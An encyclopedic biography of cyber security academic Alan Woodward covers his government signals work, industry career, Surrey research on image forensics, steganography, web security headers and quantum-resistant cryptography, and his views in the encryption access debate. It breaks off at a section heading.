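# Alan Woodward: from government signals intelligence to the University of Surrey

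## From physics to government signals work and the IT industry

Alan Woodward is a British engineer and cyber security academic. He worked in UK government intelligence in the 1980s, moved to the IT firm Logica in the early 1990s and then to Charteris, a much smaller firm, and is now a visiting professor at the University of Surrey. Newspapers and the BBC often ask him to comment on hacking and encryption. The University of Surrey's *Professor Alan Woodward* lists his subjects as cyber security, covert communications, digital forensics, cryptography and steganography (hiding the existence of a message, for example inside an image file).

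Most of the detail about Woodward's early career comes from three accounts: Michael Hill's 2020 profile in *Infosecurity Magazine*, Phil Muncaster's 2023 interview for Assured Intelligence, and a shorter Surrey biography. The first two are based on conversations with Woodward. The third shares some of their phrasing ("useless builder" appears in two of the three), so it probably goes back to him as well. Hill adds that much of the government work will never become public because it was sensitive. Where the accounts agree about the 1980s, they therefore mostly reflect Woodward's own memory. They differ in places, usually over small details.

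### Physics and signal processing at Southampton

Hill writes that Woodward studied physics at the University of Southampton in the early 1980s. Muncaster calls him a physics and astronomy student and says he followed his tutor, Tony Hey, to Southampton's Institute of Sound and Vibration Research, which seems to imply that he took his first degree elsewhere. Hill's account is more explicit. Hey appears only in Muncaster's interview, not in the Surrey biography or a short one from the University of Kent, so the tutor's move is best treated as unconfirmed.

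The accounts do agree that Woodward, a physicist, turned towards computing because of his final-year project on gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, intense flashes of gamma radiation from far outside the solar system. A detector in orbit counts gamma rays continuously, and the count rises and falls by chance. Distinguishing a burst from these chance variations would take a lot of arithmetic by hand, so the project needed a computer. The Surrey biography says this was still unusual for an undergraduate at the time.

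Muncaster says that Woodward wrote signal processing code for devices meant to test for nuclear activity. This could be the same project as the gamma-ray work, since the same kind of detector can be used for both. The first known gamma-ray bursts were found in 1967 data from the American Vela satellites, which were designed to detect nuclear explosions.

According to the Kent biography, he switched to engineering after his first degree and did postgraduate research at the Institute on adaptive filtering and new ways of recovering corrupted signals. Muncaster also mentions noise cancellation. IBM's personal computers were just coming onto the market, and Woodward told Hill that the researchers plugged specialised cards into the back of them to do the processing.

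### How an adaptive filter removes noise

An ordinary filter has fixed settings, such as passing everything below a certain pitch and blocking the rest. That fails when the noise has the same pitch as the signal or keeps changing. An adaptive filter changes its own settings as it runs. The biographies do not name the algorithms Woodward worked on, but the most common one, the least-mean-squares rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff devised at Stanford in 1960, shows the general idea.

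A pilot is speaking in a loud cockpit. One microphone, near the pilot's mouth, picks up speech and engine noise, while a second, near the engine, picks up only the engine. The noise reaches the first microphone later and fainter, with some frequencies weakened more than others, so simply subtracting the second recording from the first does not work. The filter has to learn how the noise changes along the way, which it does in three steps at each moment *n*.

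First it estimates the noise at the pilot's mouth, as a weighted sum of recent samples *x* from the engine microphone:

y(n) = w₀·x(n) + w₁·x(n−1) + w₂·x(n−2) + …

Then it subtracts this estimate from *d*, the sample from the pilot's microphone. The remainder is both the cleaned-up output and the error signal:

e(n) = d(n) − y(n)

Last, it adjusts every weight a little, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller:

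new wₖ = old wₖ + μ·e(n)·x(n−k)

The number μ (mu) sets the size of the adjustment. The rule follows from the slope of e² with respect to the weight wₖ, which is −2·e(n)·x(n−k). Moving the weight against this slope means adding a multiple of e(n)·x(n−k).

The filter adjusts to reduce the power of its output, even though the output contains the speech. If *s* is the speech and *v* is the engine noise at the pilot's mouth, the output is s + (v − y). Its average power is the power of the speech, plus the power of the leftover noise v − y, plus a cross term that averages to zero because the speech is unrelated to the engine noise. The filter can't change the speech power, so it can reduce the total only by making y resemble v.

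Suppose the filter has a single weight and the noise reaches the pilot's mouth at 0.8 times its strength at the engine, so the right weight is 0.8. The weight starts at zero, μ is 0.1, and the pilot is silent at first.

| Step | Engine microphone x | Pilot's microphone d | Estimate y | Error e | New weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.600 | 0.000 | 1.600 | 0.320 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.600 | −0.640 | −0.960 | 0.512 |
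| 3 | 2 | 1.600 | 1.024 | 0.576 | 0.627 |
| 4 | −2 | −1.600 | −1.254 | −0.346 | 0.696 |

Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap. Suppose the pilot speaks once the weight has reached 0.8, adding 0.5 to a sample. The microphone then reads 2.1, the filter subtracts 1.6, and 0.5 of clean speech comes out. But the rule treats speech as leftover noise, so it wrongly pushes the weight from 0.8 to 0.9. Speech pushes the weight down about as often as up, and a small μ keeps the wobble small but slows learning. In this example each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 4μ, so the gap grows with every step if μ is above 0.5.

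Noise is harder to remove from an intercepted transmission than in a cockpit, because the interceptor seldom has a second microphone next to the source of the noise. The filter can instead use a delayed copy of the recording as its reference. A steady hum can be predicted from earlier parts of the recording, while speech mostly cannot, so the filter predicts the hum and subtracts it.

### Government service

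Hill writes that as Woodward was finishing his research, a UK government agency happened to ask him to look at a signal it was struggling to recover and decrypt. He succeeded, and the agency offered him a job. In Hill's quotation, Woodward says he recovered the signal but does not mention decrypting it, which fits what he had been studying. Muncaster writes that the government more or less head-hunted him. The Surrey biography does not say how he was recruited and mentions only many years of government service, "including intelligence work during the Cold War".

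His next jobs involved more and more signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals to gather intelligence. Hill does not name the organisations Woodward worked for, but Muncaster does, starting with Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence. There he worked on recovering images of the ground taken from above. He was on duty in April 1986, when a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. He told Muncaster that the pictures that came in were very poor, "but we managed to recover them", and that the staff saw how bad things were. He does not say whose pictures they were or how the team restored them. The anecdote places him in government service by the spring of 1986.

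In the same interview, Woodward says that Defence Intelligence is bigger than MI5 (domestic security), SIS (foreign intelligence, also known as MI6) and GCHQ (signals intelligence and cyber) combined. Muncaster gives no staff numbers to support this, so other accounts should not repeat it as fact.

Woodward next worked on undersea signals, though the two interviews describe different kinds of work. In Hill's profile, he worked on a new type of underwater detection system. Submarines communicate by sound, he explained, and the difficulty was to find the signal in what looked like noise and then decrypt it. Muncaster describes a stint with the navy intercepting signals from undersea cables, which went well until the Russians noticed and began to encrypt the traffic. Woodward may well have done both, or one of the writers may have compressed a longer story.

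Encryption changed the job, because an adaptive filter can clean up a faint or damaged signal but can't make an encrypted message readable. That takes cryptanalysis, which means recovering the content of encrypted messages without being given the key. Hill dates this part of the work to the mid-1980s and says it covered radio, telephone and satellite traffic. According to Muncaster, it led Woodward to GCHQ, where he studied how adversaries had broken into British systems and how Britain could break into theirs.

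Woodward told both interviewers that he is bad at building things and much better at taking them apart. Only Hill's profile describes his method. He tries to think like the people who built a system, asks what they assumed when they decided it was secure, and then looks for a case where the assumption is false. He told Hill that builders often do not imagine that anyone will try to take their work apart.

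He gives no examples from his own service, but a famous older case shows how this works. A one-time pad is a list of random digits that the sender adds to the digits of a message, dropping any tens that carry over. If the message digit is 7 and the pad digit is 5, the sender transmits 2. Mathematicians can prove that the result is unbreakable without the pad, provided that nobody uses a page twice. Suppose somebody reuses a page for a second message that has a 2 in the same position. The sender adds the same 5 and transmits 7. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second transmission from the first gets 2 − 7, which becomes 5 after adding ten. The difference between the original digits, 7 − 2, is also 5, because the pad digit cancels out. What remains is a combination of two ordinary messages, which a patient analyst can often separate by guessing likely words. In 1942 Soviet printers duplicated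 thousands of pad pages, and American and British codebreakers spent decades using this mistake to read parts of the traffic, without ever finding a flaw in the mathematics.

Woodward told Hill that the part of government work he liked best was the urgent operational jobs, in which a team had to grasp a need quickly, build something and get it into use. He left in the early 1990s, when the Cold War was over and the government needed fewer intelligence officers. None of the accounts gives exact dates, but these limits allow for a government career of between five and ten years, which is a little short for the "many years" in the official biographies.

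### Logica and Charteris

Woodward followed his commanding officer out of government and into Logica, one of Britain's best-known software companies. Three colleagues from a computer sciences company had founded it in London in 1969, according to The Independent, and it floated on the stock market in 1983. Hill credits Logica with designing the SWIFT network, which banks use to send each other instructions for international payments. But David Mann, the firm's fourth employee and later its managing director, said only that it worked on the preliminary design studies, in the Archives of IT's *David Mann Full Interview Transcript* (2017). Mann thought CHAPS, the same-day clearing system for British banks that went live around 1984, was probably just as important to the firm's reputation. Logica had also studied the ARPA Network, the American forerunner of the internet, and then won the contract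 to build a similar European research network. All of this happened well before Woodward arrived.

He told Hill that his own work there was on large systems for air traffic control, energy, utilities and the military. He installed some of the most powerful computers of the time, acted as design authority (the person responsible for the technical design) and negotiated contracts worth millions of pounds. The hardest part was often physical, since a single system could need a huge hall with air conditioning and chilled water.

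Some of these systems had to keep working even under attack, which is much harder to engineer than protection against ordinary breakdowns. The usual defence against breakdowns is duplication. If a computer gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred, a system that takes the majority answer from three of them goes wrong only when at least two fail together, which happens about three times in ten thousand. But the calculation assumes that the machines fail independently. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software can use it on all three at once, so the duplication no longer helps. Woodward had spent the previous years looking for this sort of builder's assumption from the attacker's side. He told Hill that the underlying methods of protecting and breaking into systems have changed little since then, and that people were always part of the problem.

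In 1997 he left for Charteris, a young consultancy. Hill says he went to help it grow alongside former colleagues, Surrey that he helped to build it "from a start-up", and Muncaster that he helped to "spin out" the business. A spin-out is normally a part of a larger company that the parent turns into a separate one, but the other evidence does not suggest that Charteris began that way. Zonebourse's investor database entry *Clifford S Preddy* dates the founding to February 1996, more than a year before Woodward joined, and lists Preddy, a former Logica officer, as one of the two founders. Such databases make mistakes, but David Pickering also came from Logica. According to The Wall Street Transcript, he had spent eleven years there and run its energy and utilities division before he joined Charteris in July 1997, and he became chief executive two years later. People from Logica clearly filled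 the senior posts, which is enough to explain "spin out" without supposing that Logica created the company.

The name Charteris reflected the firm's plan to hire experienced people, most of them Chartered Engineers or the equivalent in IT, at a time when many rivals sent large groups of new graduates to each client. Woodward became chief technology officer. Clients called the firm in when projects had gone wrong, and an outsider compared it to Red Adair, the Texan who made his career putting out oil-well fires.

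Muncaster's account differs from Hill's in saying that Woodward was "basically doing the same thing" at Charteris as at GCHQ, on both attack and defence. Judging by the publications listed on the Surrey page, his public work in the mid-2000s, at least, looks more like Hill's version. His articles from 2005 and 2006 are mostly about how to build software, with titles such as *Software Factories* and *Winning success from Babbage's failure*, while those from 2007 turn sharply towards steganography and quantum cryptography. Publications are an imperfect guide to client work, though, and secret work would not appear in a trade magazine.

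Charteris floated in 2000. The Surrey biography and Muncaster both correctly name the London Stock Exchange, but the exchange runs more than one market. Sword Group's *Recommended Cash Acquisition of Charteris Plc by Sword Soft Limited* (2014) shows that Charteris shares were trading on AIM when Sword, a Luxembourg-based IT company, took the firm over. In the year of the flotation, the London Stock Exchange's *AIM Has 500 Companies As Market Value Reaches £16 Billion* (2000) described AIM as London's market for "growing and fledgling companies", which fits a four-year-old consultancy. Charteris therefore probably floated on AIM, although companies sometimes move there later from the main market.

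Woodward acknowledged to Hill that having outside shareholders created a difficulty, because investors want growth and profit, but Charteris sometimes had to tell a client that it could not help and walk away. He thought the trust this earned was worth more in the long run than the lost fees. He stayed a director for many years. By January 2014, holders of 96.58% of the shares had accepted Sword's offer, and Sword planned to end trading in them. Woodward remains a director of other technology businesses and works as an independent consultant to government and private organisations.

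### Advice to Europol

His best-documented advisory work was for Europol, the European Union's police agency. Hill says he was on an initial panel of three outside advisers, who helped the agency assess the threats it faced and outline how police forces across Europe might meet them.

On the available evidence, this panel is much more likely to have started in 2013 or 2014 than in the mid-2000s, although Hill mentions it straight after describing the experience Woodward had gathered by the mid-2000s. The part of Europol that Woodward is known to have advised, the European Cybercrime Centre, opened only in January 2013, so the panel cannot be older than that if it served the Centre. It could be older if it advised Europol more generally, but none of the biographies gives a year. The first firm date is September 2014, when the Surrey list records him as a contributing author of the *Internet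 Organised Crime Threat Assessment*, Europol's regular survey of online crime. The list also includes him for the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions.

The experience left him critical of British police. He told Muncaster that they were not drawing on outside expertise as their European counterparts did, and that he did not know why. Muncaster still described him as an adviser to the Centre in a 2023 article, but his Surrey biography, on a page listing publications up to August 2026, describes the role as a past one.

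## The Surrey professorship, research and professional fellowships

Woodward told Hill that he would have gone into academia from the start if the government had not offered him a job. He kept in touch with people who had stayed in universities, and some of them later asked him to give guest lectures on cyber security. He later mentored a PhD student and took up applied research on digital watermarking, much of it at the University of Surrey. Surrey then asked him to continue the work as a visiting professor.

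None of Woodward's biographies gives the year of his appointment at Surrey. Hill wrote in 2020 that he had supported academic work for 15 years, which suggests a start in about 2005, but that may be when the lectures began, with the professorship coming later. Ho, a watermarking specialist and later Woodward's co-author, arrived at Surrey in 2006, according to *Anthony TS Ho*, a short biography on the training website Coursalytics. Woodward's byline on *Picture this*, a 2007 article for the British Computer Society (BCS), named only Charteris. By December 2009, the catalogue entry for a paper he wrote with Ho gave Surrey's computing department as their institution. An appointment between 2007 and 2009 fits best, though the byline is weak evidence because he may have been writing for his firm.

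### Teaching as a "professor in practice"

A visiting professorship is usually a part-time appointment for someone whose main work is elsewhere. Surrey pays no fee for it. The university's *Visiting Academic Staff Procedures* allow faculties to reimburse reasonable expenses and require visitors to accept the university's rules on intellectual property. In a 2018 Q&A with Infosecurity Magazine, Woodward said he was not a full-time academic but "a 'professor in practice'", who saw new research while still working on organisations' everyday problems.

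Woodward teaches both undergraduates and master's students, according to *Alan Woodward*, his RSA Conference speaker biography. He told Hill that he does not run whole modules but comes in for particular topics, often in the lab. One of his labs covers Wireshark, a program that records the packets of data crossing a network and displays their contents. Anyone who logs in to an unencrypted website while it is running can find their password in the recording, which shows why encryption is needed. He also introduces students to penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

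Woodward thinks computer science degrees are often too theoretical. He makes students present their findings because, he told Muncaster, they can't just put up the code. He finds it harder to teach the habit of asking how somebody could misuse a system, and he says the industry needs "architects rather than bricklayers". He told Hill that lecturing to a hundred or so students, some of them on their phones, can be "soul-destroying".

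### Hiding messages in pictures

Watermarking, which brought Woodward to Surrey, is closely related to steganography. Both hide data in a file. Steganography succeeds if nobody suspects the data is there, while a watermark usually has to survive copying and compression. Film and music companies use watermarks to track their files, according to Increment's *The mystery of steganography*.

In *Picture this*, Woodward explained why a hidden message can be more dangerous than an encrypted one. "Bring us your invoice by Monday" looks harmless, but its initials spell BUY IBM. Replacing each letter of BUY IBM with the next one in the alphabet gives CVZ JCN, which is obviously a code.

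His main example was what he called "bit twiddling". A computer stores the shade of a grey pixel as a binary number, typically of eight bits. Changing the last bit of 10011011 turns 155 into 154, a difference too small to see. The last bits of eight pixels can therefore hold one letter. Woodward estimated that a picture of 256 by 256 pixels could hide about 5,000 words, but in this simplest version its 65,536 pixels would hold only 8,192 letters and spaces, or about 1,400 words. A colour picture, which has three numbers per pixel, could hold about 4,100 words, or more than 5,000 if the text were compressed first.

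In *Hiding In Plain Sight*, Woodward (2012) admitted that nobody really knew how many people used steganography. He objected to the usual assumption that the threat must be negligible because investigators had not found the technique in mass use. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't show how large the threat is.

### Finding the camera behind a picture

The first research papers on Woodward's Surrey list are about identifying which camera took a photograph. *Image forensics of digital cameras by analysing image variations* (Bateman, Ho and Woodward, 2009) applies statistical process control, a method used in factories. A factory measures its products as they are made and plots the results on a chart with an upper and a lower limit. A point outside the limits suggests that something other than chance has affected the process.

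Suppose an investigator photographs the same grey card eight times, and the pictures have average brightnesses of 120, 121, 119, 120, 122, 120, 119 and 121. The mean is 120.25. Consecutive pictures differ by 1.57 on average, and dividing this by 1.128, a standard conversion factor, gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.39. Control limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the mean, here at about 116.1 and 124.4. If the variation is random and follows a bell curve, only about three pictures in a thousand will fall outside these limits, so a ninth picture with an average of 126 would be worth investigating.

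The 2009 study covered six low-end cameras and one mid-range camera. Variation was about 21% for the low-end cameras and about 1% for the mid-range one. The gap is large, but one camera can't represent mid-range cameras in general. Telling low-end cameras from better ones is also much easier than linking a photograph to one particular camera, which a court would usually need.

The three published a follow-up in 2010, using devices that included two iPhones, a Nokia phone and a Leica camera. They added the Western Electric rules, which also flag suspicious patterns inside the limits. For example, eight points in a row on the same side of the mean should happen by chance only about once in 128 tries. They also used a running average that gives recent pictures more weight and so picks up slow drift. They aimed to find each device's least stable feature and use it as a fingerprint. Jan Lukáš,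 Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan had already shown in 2006 that a rival method, based on tiny differences between the pixels of a sensor, can identify an individual camera.

### Security headers on a million websites

In 2017 Woodward published *Analysis of the adoption of security headers in HTTP* with William Buchanan, a professor at Edinburgh Napier University, and Scott Helme, a web security researcher. They measured how many popular websites use some simple protections called security headers, which are instructions the server sends to the browser along with a page. One of these, a content security policy, lists the places from which the browser may load scripts, so that a script an attacker has slipped into a comment, for example, does not run. Another, strict transport security, makes the browser use only encrypted connections to that site in future.

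The data came from crawls in August 2015 and May 2017 of the million sites that the web traffic firm Alexa ranked most popular. One server processed the list in 250 parallel batches of 4,000 sites, which took about 12 hours. The crawler requested each home page over an unencrypted connection, followed any redirects and recorded the headers. It counted a site as encrypted only if the site automatically redirected visitors to an encrypted connection, since few people type "https" into the address bar.

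In *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) repeated the exercise in June 2026 with a newer ranking, Tranco. The percentages below are shares of the sites that responded, about 842,000 in 2017 and 819,002 in 2026.

| Feature | 2015 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects to an encrypted connection | 6.7% | 24.8% | 80.3% |
| Strict transport security | 1.2% | 5.4% | 30.9% |
| Content security policy | 0.15% | 1.6% | 20.8% |
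| Grade F for headers overall | not reported | 82.7% | 53.8% |

In 2017, 163,183 sites redirected visitors to an encrypted connection but did not send the strict transport header. A visitor who typed the plain address still began with an unencrypted request, which someone on the same café wifi could intercept.

The grades are less reliable than the counts. In 2017 a site could get an A+ only by using public key pinning, which tells browsers to accept only certain encryption keys for that site. The paper cited a warning that a mistake with pinning could lock visitors out, and browsers have since dropped the feature. A header can also be present but weak. Helme found that 46.8% of content security policies in 2026 still allowed scripts written directly into the page, which removes much of the protection. On the other hand, the crawls looked only at home pages, and some sites protect just their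 login and payment pages.

### Quantum computers and public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The best-known scheme, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is impractical on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to recover the primes. Buchanan and Woodward (2016), in *Will quantum computers be the end of public key encryption?*, examined how serious this threat was and what could replace RSA.

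Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. Divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the factors are 3 and 5. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern, but a large quantum computer could do it quickly.

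Quantum computers speed up only some calculations, and Woodward (2016) also complained on his blog about the belief that they speed up everything. Of the 57 quantum algorithms in a catalogue that Buchanan and Woodward consulted, only 27 gave the kind of enormous speed-up that threatens RSA, and those relied on a handful of basic techniques. They thought a new class of quantum algorithm highly unlikely. Encryption based on different mathematics should therefore survive, and they expected lattice schemes to prevail. Breaking a lattice scheme means solving a problem such as finding the shortest route between points on a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The weak point in their argument is the inference that mathematicians are unlikely to find a new class of algorithm because they had not found one by 2016.

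They were more doubtful about quantum key distribution, which sends keys as single particles of light so that eavesdropping disturbs them. It needs expensive equipment, and the record distance was then between 150 and 300 kilometres. Longer links need relay stations, which an attacker could target.

Ten years later, Buchanan and Woodward's preference for lattice schemes looks sound. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and its standard for agreeing keys uses a close relative of the schemes they favoured. They also wrote that a signature scheme called Rainbow showed promise, and that early schemes based on maps between elliptic curves remained unbroken. But in 2022 researchers using ordinary computers broke both Rainbow and the leading candidate based on such maps.

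They wrote that "the facts indicate" a quantum computer able to threaten public-key encryption would exist by 2025, but no such machine was publicly known by the end of that year. This error in timing matters less than it might seem, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. They ended the paper by asking whether replacement encryption would be in wide use in time. Helme reported in June 2026 that post-quantum cryptography had reached nearly half the web.

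### Satellite networks and crowdsourced data

The two papers from 2025 are about gathering reliable data from volunteers. *LEOScope*, by Fadaei, Tiwari and colleagues, describes a network of test stations for satellite internet services such as Starlink. The satellites fly low, at about 27,000 kilometres an hour, so a ground station can stay connected to each one for only three to six minutes. Connection quality also changes with latitude, so the team wants stations all over the world.

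Volunteers host many of the stations, where researchers run experiments remotely. An experiment pauses when the host needs the connection, which probably skews the data towards times when the host is using little bandwidth. Researchers can also schedule tests for predictable events, such as a satellite passing out of view, or set them to start in bad weather.

Workshop slides by Fadaei, Sastry and colleagues, also titled *LEOScope*, list stations in eight countries and Antarctica, but none in Asia or South America. According to the slides, the Nigerian station depends on a team member's brother, a salesman, who restarts the dish after power cuts when someone calls him on WhatsApp. Woodward is ninth of ten authors on the paper, but this is little guide to how much of the work he did.

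*Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar et al., 2025) reviews how platforms such as OpenStreetMap, Wikipedia, YouTube and Waze decide which contributions to trust. Woodward is the last of its four authors, all from Surrey. They read the platforms' documentation and searched five databases for academic papers, finding 896 records. Screening cut these to 268, and reading those in full left 55.

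The review divides trustworthiness into accuracy, reliability (whether independent reports agree over time) and credibility (the contributor's record). Many platforms give more weight to people whose earlier contributions were good. This rewards care, but it can let a small group of established users dominate. Accuracy is hard to check. Most methods for OpenStreetMap compare it with an official map, but volunteer maps are most useful where the official map is missing or out of date.

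Gheyas and colleagues propose better AI tools, clearer reputation scores and moderation spread across more people. Their review included only papers that offered practical solutions, so it covers what researchers have suggested well but gives little indication of how often those suggestions fail.

### How much of the output is research

The University of Surrey lists 79 items under Woodward's publications, of which 64 are journalism, trade articles or similar pieces for a general audience. One of these appears twice. Another four are Europol reports and one is a software tool.

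Only seven are peer-reviewed papers: the two on cameras; those on website headers, quantum computers and LEOScope; a 2017 paper on cryptography across industries; and a 2018 IEEE magazine article on information hiding. Three are preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. One is the paper on crowdsourced data, and the other two, both from 2026, are on frontier AI and access to encrypted messages.

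Woodward told Infosecurity Magazine that writing papers was the worst part of his job, because the field moves faster than academic publishing. He accepted that peer review is vital for fundamental research, but used social media and the news to reach people in time.

### Fellowships and chartered titles

Woodward is a fellow of three professional bodies and holds four professional titles. The table gives the usual requirements in outline.

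| Title | Awarding body | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow | British Computer Society | Senior standing or a notable contribution in IT, which the society assesses |
| Fellow | Institute of Physics | A senior-level contribution to physics or its use, which the institute assesses |
| Fellow | Royal Statistical Society | An interest in statistics, with no qualification needed |
| Chartered Engineer | Engineering Council, through a licensed institution | Master's-level knowledge or the equivalent, proof of competence and an interview |
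| Chartered Physicist | Institute of Physics | Master's-level physics or the equivalent, and proof of professional competence |
| Chartered IT Professional | British Computer Society | Experience and competence at a senior level, which other professionals assess |
| EUR ING (European Engineer) | Engineers Europe | About seven years of engineering education and experience; British applicants must already be Chartered Engineers |

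The Surrey biography presents all three fellowships as recognition of his contributions. That is reasonable for the computing and physics fellowships, but fellowship of the Royal Statistical Society is its ordinary form of membership, open to anyone who applies and pays. The society assesses people for a separate title, Chartered Statistician, which his biographies do not list. The Surrey biography also gives the title "Chartered IT Practitioner", but the British Computer Society's term is Chartered IT Professional.

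Woodward told Hill that he and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the UK on defending its networks, often discussed whether cyber security should have a comparable status. If so, somebody would have to decide which body should award it and whether that body should also approve university courses, as happens in engineering. He did not expect the status to solve the shortage of skilled people. Muncaster put the UK shortfall at 57,000 people in 2022, up 73% in a year. Woodward wanted more school leavers to try the field.

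The UK Cyber Security Council, which launched in 2021, awards the title of Chartered Cyber Security Professional. As with Chartered Engineer, people can do the work without the title.

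## Commentary for the BBC and the press, and the argument over encryption

Woodward often wrote for the press because academic journals were too slow for urgent news. The University of Surrey lists 16 items for a general audience from 2012 alone: six articles for the BBC, six for Scientific American, three for the security blog Naked Security and a video for the Royal Geographical Society.

Many of Woodward's titles state a position. *The internet is broken - we need to start over* (BBC, February 2012) called for building a new internet rather than repairing the old one. Four months later, he warned that changing the internet's governance was risky, again for the BBC. With Steve Schneider, a computer scientist at Surrey, he wrote in Scientific American that electronic voting should be commonplace but that bad experiences had made voters wary.

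In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its mass surveillance. Woodward responded with *Treat NSA leaks with care – national security is on the line* in The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. So his later opposition to government demands on encryption does not come from a general hostility to intelligence agencies.

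In April 2014 Woodward advised readers not to panic about Heartbleed but to have a "spring clean" anyway. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many of the world's websites. A visitor's computer could check that the connection was still open by sending the server a short word, stating its length, and asking for it back. The server did not check the stated length, so anyone who sent five letters and claimed to have sent 5,000 got back the word plus 4,995 characters from the server's memory, which might include passwords.

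That December, after hackers published internal files from Sony Pictures, Woodward called North Korea the prime suspect but said there were many potential culprits. The FBI blamed North Korea the same month, and US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018.

The Surrey list includes a BBC article about Christmas and cyber security every December from 2013 to 2017, but no journalism between 2018 and May 2025, when Woodward and Daniel Gardham wrote in The Conversation about SIM-swap fraud. In this fraud, a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the login codes banks send by text.

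In the years between, the public mostly saw Woodward quoted in other people's reports. These quotations are weaker evidence of his views than his own articles, because a journalist chooses a sentence or two and usually leaves out the reasoning. There is also a long interview and a research paper on encryption, his main subject in these years.

### How end-to-end encryption works

An ordinary email service encrypts messages on their way to the company's computers, where the company can read them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can decrypt the messages. Their phones must therefore agree on a key without revealing it to the company that carries the messages. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976.

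Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice's phone picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. Bob's phone does the same with its own secret number, 3, and sends 10. Alice's phone then raises 10 to the power 7, and Bob's raises 17 to the power 3. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 14, which is their key. The company has seen 17 and 10 but not 14. It could try every possibility with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

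The company still has some power, because it tells Alice's phone which number is Bob's and who else is in the conversation. Several proposals for police access use this power.

### Exceptional access and client-side scanning

Exceptional access, which critics call a backdoor, is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, describes one version, key escrow, in which a trusted third party keeps copies of users' keys in case the government needs them.

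In 2018 Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed "crumpling", which would weaken each key just enough for a government to break it at great expense. The cost would rule out mass surveillance but allow a few important investigations. Woodward responded that June in Jane's Intelligence Review with an article titled *Crumpling Fails To Settle The Encryption Debate*.

In client-side scanning, software on the phone checks each picture against a database of known child abuse images before the app encrypts it, and reports any match. The encryption itself is unchanged. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it after heavy criticism. Supporters say nobody reads innocent messages. Opponents reply that the same software could search for anything a government adds to the database.

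### Woodward's objection and the alternatives he accepts

In 2023 Woodward told Muncaster that the choice was "very binary": either everyone has security and privacy, including criminals, or nobody does. The technical argument is that a key works for anyone who obtains it, not just the police, so a store of keys for millions of people would attract hostile intelligence services.

He also had a political objection, which would still apply if somebody solved the technical problem. He said that the justification for access changes, from drugs one year to terrorism the next, and that at that time it was child protection. He feared that a power introduced for one purpose would end in mass surveillance.

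Woodward accepts that police need evidence. He supports equipment interference, the UK legal term for authorised hacking of devices by police or intelligence agencies. Hacking a phone lets them read messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted, and he pointed out that a judge has to approve each use. In Jane's in 2017, he had already described the method as a way round encryption.

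His other main example was EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with tens of thousands of criminal users. In 2020 French investigators sent malicious software to the phones and copied their messages, which led to hundreds of arrests in Britain alone. But the operation collected messages from the whole service rather than from individual named suspects. He also cited Anom, which the FBI secretly ran and whose app sent investigators a copy of every message. These operations differ from exceptional access mainly in their targets, since they did not affect the encryption that the general public uses.

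### The case for access

Police say that hacking one phone at a time is not enough. In April 2024 European police chiefs, including the head of Britain's National Crime Agency, issued a joint declaration about the spread of end-to-end encryption. They wanted technology companies to remain able to hand over a suspect's data when the law requires it and to spot abuse on their own services. Hacking doesn't replace spotting abuse, because police first need to know whose phone to hack.

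Ian Levy of the National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ made the best-known technical proposal in November 2018. They accepted that governments should not expect access every time or have unlimited access. They suggested that a company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat. Everything would stay encrypted, but the chat would have one more "end". This method needs no central store of keys, and they compared it to the clips once used to tap telephone lines.

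In May 2019, 47 organisations, companies and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, replied in an open letter. They objected that the app would have to hide the extra participant, so no user could trust the list of people in a conversation. The company would also have to build this ability into everybody's app, even to use it on only a few suspects. Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

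Others have tried to describe acceptable access. *Seldom* (2024), which describes an anonymity network that can identify selected users, says that only authorised bodies should have access, that they should be able to act quickly in an emergency, and that users should be able to see when an agency loses its access for abusing it. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, suggested building on the backup feature that many messaging apps already have. Police would get whatever was on the suspect's devices when a warrant took effect, but not messages already deleted, which is much less than a master key would give them.

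### The prediction about WhatsApp and Signal

Woodward gave the interview to Muncaster while Parliament was debating the Online Safety Bill, which would let the regulator, Ofcom, order messaging services to look for child abuse material. He said "all that will happen" was that companies like WhatsApp and Signal would leave the country, weakening security for most people in the UK.

The bill became law in October 2023, and neither company left. A minister had told the House of Lords the month before that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom had not used the power by the end of 2025. As worded, Woodward's forecast was wrong, but both companies had threatened to leave if they were forced to weaken their encryption, and neither had received such an order.

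### The order to Apple

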